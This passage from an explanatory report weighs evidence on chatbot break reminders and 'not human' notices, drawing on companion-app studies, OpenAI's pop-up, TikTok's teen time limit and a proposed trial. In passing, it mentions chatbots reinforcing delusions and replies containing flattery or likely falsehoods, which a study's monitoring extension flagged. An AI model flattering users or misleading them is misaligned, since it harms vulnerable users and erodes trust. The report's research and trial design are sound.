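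More confiding could also deepen dependence on the chatbot, though one study offers mildly reassuring evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. People who used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it at the follow-up (odds ratio 1.95), but there was no significant difference for people who disclosed more about themselves (odds ratio 0.85).

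The data on loneliness among chatbot users don't show how those users would react to reminders. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a sample of chatbot users in which 90 percent were lonely, a much higher rate than among comparable students. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively. Either finding could arise because unhappy people turn to chatbots. The findings do show that many users are vulnerable, which is a reason to test reminders on them, but reminders might help vulnerable people as easily as harm them.

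The concern about timing has the least evidence but involves the most serious harm. Campos-Castillo mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. The worry is that a reminder could strengthen such a wish by emphasizing the distance between user and chatbot. One case can't show how often this happens, and the UW-Milwaukee account doesn't indicate that a reminder contributed to this death. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations, but the three-hour schedules apply regardless of how emotional a conversation is.

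Supporters of reminders could answer that they can be combined with other measures. An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations, but also recommends that chatbots stop reinforcing delusions and direct people at risk to human support. Supporters could add that a message too weak to loosen an attachment is probably too weak to cause much distress. That may be true for the average user, but it is less reassuring about a small group of isolated people, whose reactions would hardly affect the average in an experiment like the one on banners.

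Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't oppose all reminders. The Independent reports that they want researchers to find out when companies should send them and when they shouldn't. On the present evidence, their argument justifies that research but doesn't establish that reminders do more harm than good.

### Interrupting a long session

A reminder can make people stop and notice the time even if it teaches them nothing. OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025, and its *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows an example. During a long session, OpenAI uses a pop-up to tell users that they have been chatting for a while and ask whether this is a good time for a break. The pop-up has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

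Neither button is labeled as a way to leave. The option to turn back was the most effective part of one sec's design, so a "Stop for now" button might be worth testing. OpenAI didn't announce how long a session must last before the reminder appears, or publish figures on how many people stop when they see it. 9to5Mac (2025), writing "without seeing actual data", doubted that the reminders would do much.

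According to a press report that the MIT Media Lab republished, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions after a study with MIT reported troubling findings about heavy users. Some employees thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company adopted the reminders only months later, after learning how badly some users were affected. In July 2026, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds teen safety & learning tools to ChatGPT* that teenagers would get the reminders more often.

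The closest evidence on whether such prompts work comes from TikTok. It set a default daily limit of 60 minutes for teenagers, who could enter a passcode to continue. Kentucky's attorney general sued TikTok in October 2024 and blacked out parts of the complaint, but journalists at Kentucky Public Radio could read the hidden text by copying and pasting it. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) describe that text in *States probed TikTok for years*.

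In TikTok's own tests of the tool, teenagers' average use fell by about 1.4 percent, from roughly 108.5 minutes a day to 107. According to the complaint, TikTok judged the tool by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". An executive said separate videos encouraging users to take a break were a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

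TikTok replied that the complaint cherry-picks misleading quotations and takes outdated documents out of context. A state court has since refused to dismiss the case, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can't Scroll Past Kentucky's Lawsuit*, but that doesn't mean the court accepted the allegations. Allyn and colleagues also don't give the number of teenagers tested or a margin of error.

The average may understate the effect on the teenagers who saw the prompt. If half of all the teenagers never reached 60 minutes, the drop among the other half would be about 3 minutes. That is still tiny for a prompt that requires a passcode, which takes more effort than OpenAI's single click.

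Chatbot users might respond to reminders differently from TikTok users. TikTok keeps showing new videos, but a chatbot replies only after the user types, so every reply is already a chance to stop. That might make a reminder easier to follow, or it might mean the reminder adds little. A lonely user may also find it harder to leave a companion chatbot than a video feed.

The legal reminders also come much later than TikTok's, which appeared after one hour of total use in a day. California and New York require them after three hours of continuing conversation. Someone who opens a companion app 40 times a day for five minutes uses it for more than three hours but may never see a reminder. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults' answers suggested that how often people use a chatbot, and how their use changes over time, may indicate dependence better than session length.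 Counting total daily use would reach more of these users, but it would also interrupt people who spend the day working with a chatbot.

Long sessions may still be worth interrupting for other reasons. Of the 185 harm reports, 29 mentioned lost sleep and 24 mentioned compulsive use. A reminder at one in the morning could help someone get more sleep that night, even if they returned to the chatbot the next day. It seems less promising for compulsive users, since part of their problem is that they want to stop and can't.

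*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), the closest field study on chatbots, tested warnings about particular replies rather than reminders to take breaks. In the study, 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude installed a browser extension in which a second AI model checked each reply for problems such as flattery or likely falsehoods. The extension only recorded these problems in the first week, but in the second it displayed a small marker under the reply, which users could click for an explanation.

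Nearly all the users said they had become more aware of possible harms, but Elangovan and colleagues found no clear change in their behavior. The number of replies that the extension analyzed rose from 3,171 in the first week to 3,503 in the second. This increase isn't evidence that the markers encouraged use, because the study had no control group and participants could earn a bonus of up to $40 for rating the markers, which gave them a reason to keep chatting.

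### A trial of break reminders

There appears to be no published trial of break reminders in a chatbot, though a company could run one fairly easily. Chen and Gero list an earlier design, made for another kind of app, that interrupts people after 20 minutes and asks whether they want to exit or continue. A chatbot company could adapt it by randomly assigning users to one of five versions.

| What users see after 20 minutes | What the comparison would show |
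|---|---|
| Nothing | How long people chat without a reminder |
| "Exit" and "Continue" buttons only | Whether an interruption is enough |
| The buttons and a suggestion to take a break | Whether the suggestion adds anything |
| The buttons and a statement that the chatbot is not human | Whether the statement helps or harms |
| The buttons and both messages | Whether the messages work better together |

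The main outcome should be total chatbot use per day, including rival products, because a person who exits may return ten minutes later or open another app. Researchers should also record use at night and ask regularly about loneliness and distress. With users' permission, they could measure how much people confide after each message. To test the concern about timing, they could randomly delay some reminders until an emotional conversation has ended. Every version would have to direct people in crisis to help. The trial should last several months, since users may get used to a pop-up, as the students with Android phones did to permission warnings.

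The trial would have to be large to detect an effect as small as TikTok's. Suppose daily use varies between people with a standard deviation of 80 minutes (an invented figure). By the standard calculation, detecting a drop of 1.5 minutes would take about 45,000 people in each group, while a drop of 10 minutes would take only about 1,000. A university would struggle to recruit the larger number. OpenAI would not, as ChatGPT's users were already sending more than three billion messages a day in August 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*

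The new laws make part of this trial harder, because a companion chatbot company can't withhold the required notices from users in New York or from users in California it knows are minors. It could still test different wording, or earlier reminders on top of the required ones, and it could include a control group of adults elsewhere who get no reminders.

Differences between the laws may also let researchers study the reminders' effects using existing records. New York began requiring reminders for all adults in November 2025, while California requires them only where a chatbot could mislead people. If a company turned them on only in New York, researchers could compare how adults' use changed in the two states before and after that date. If it turned them on everywhere at once, this comparison couldn't isolate their effect. California's annual reports, which begin in July 2027, won't provide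 the necessary data, because the usage figure they require is the number of times a company referred users to crisis services.
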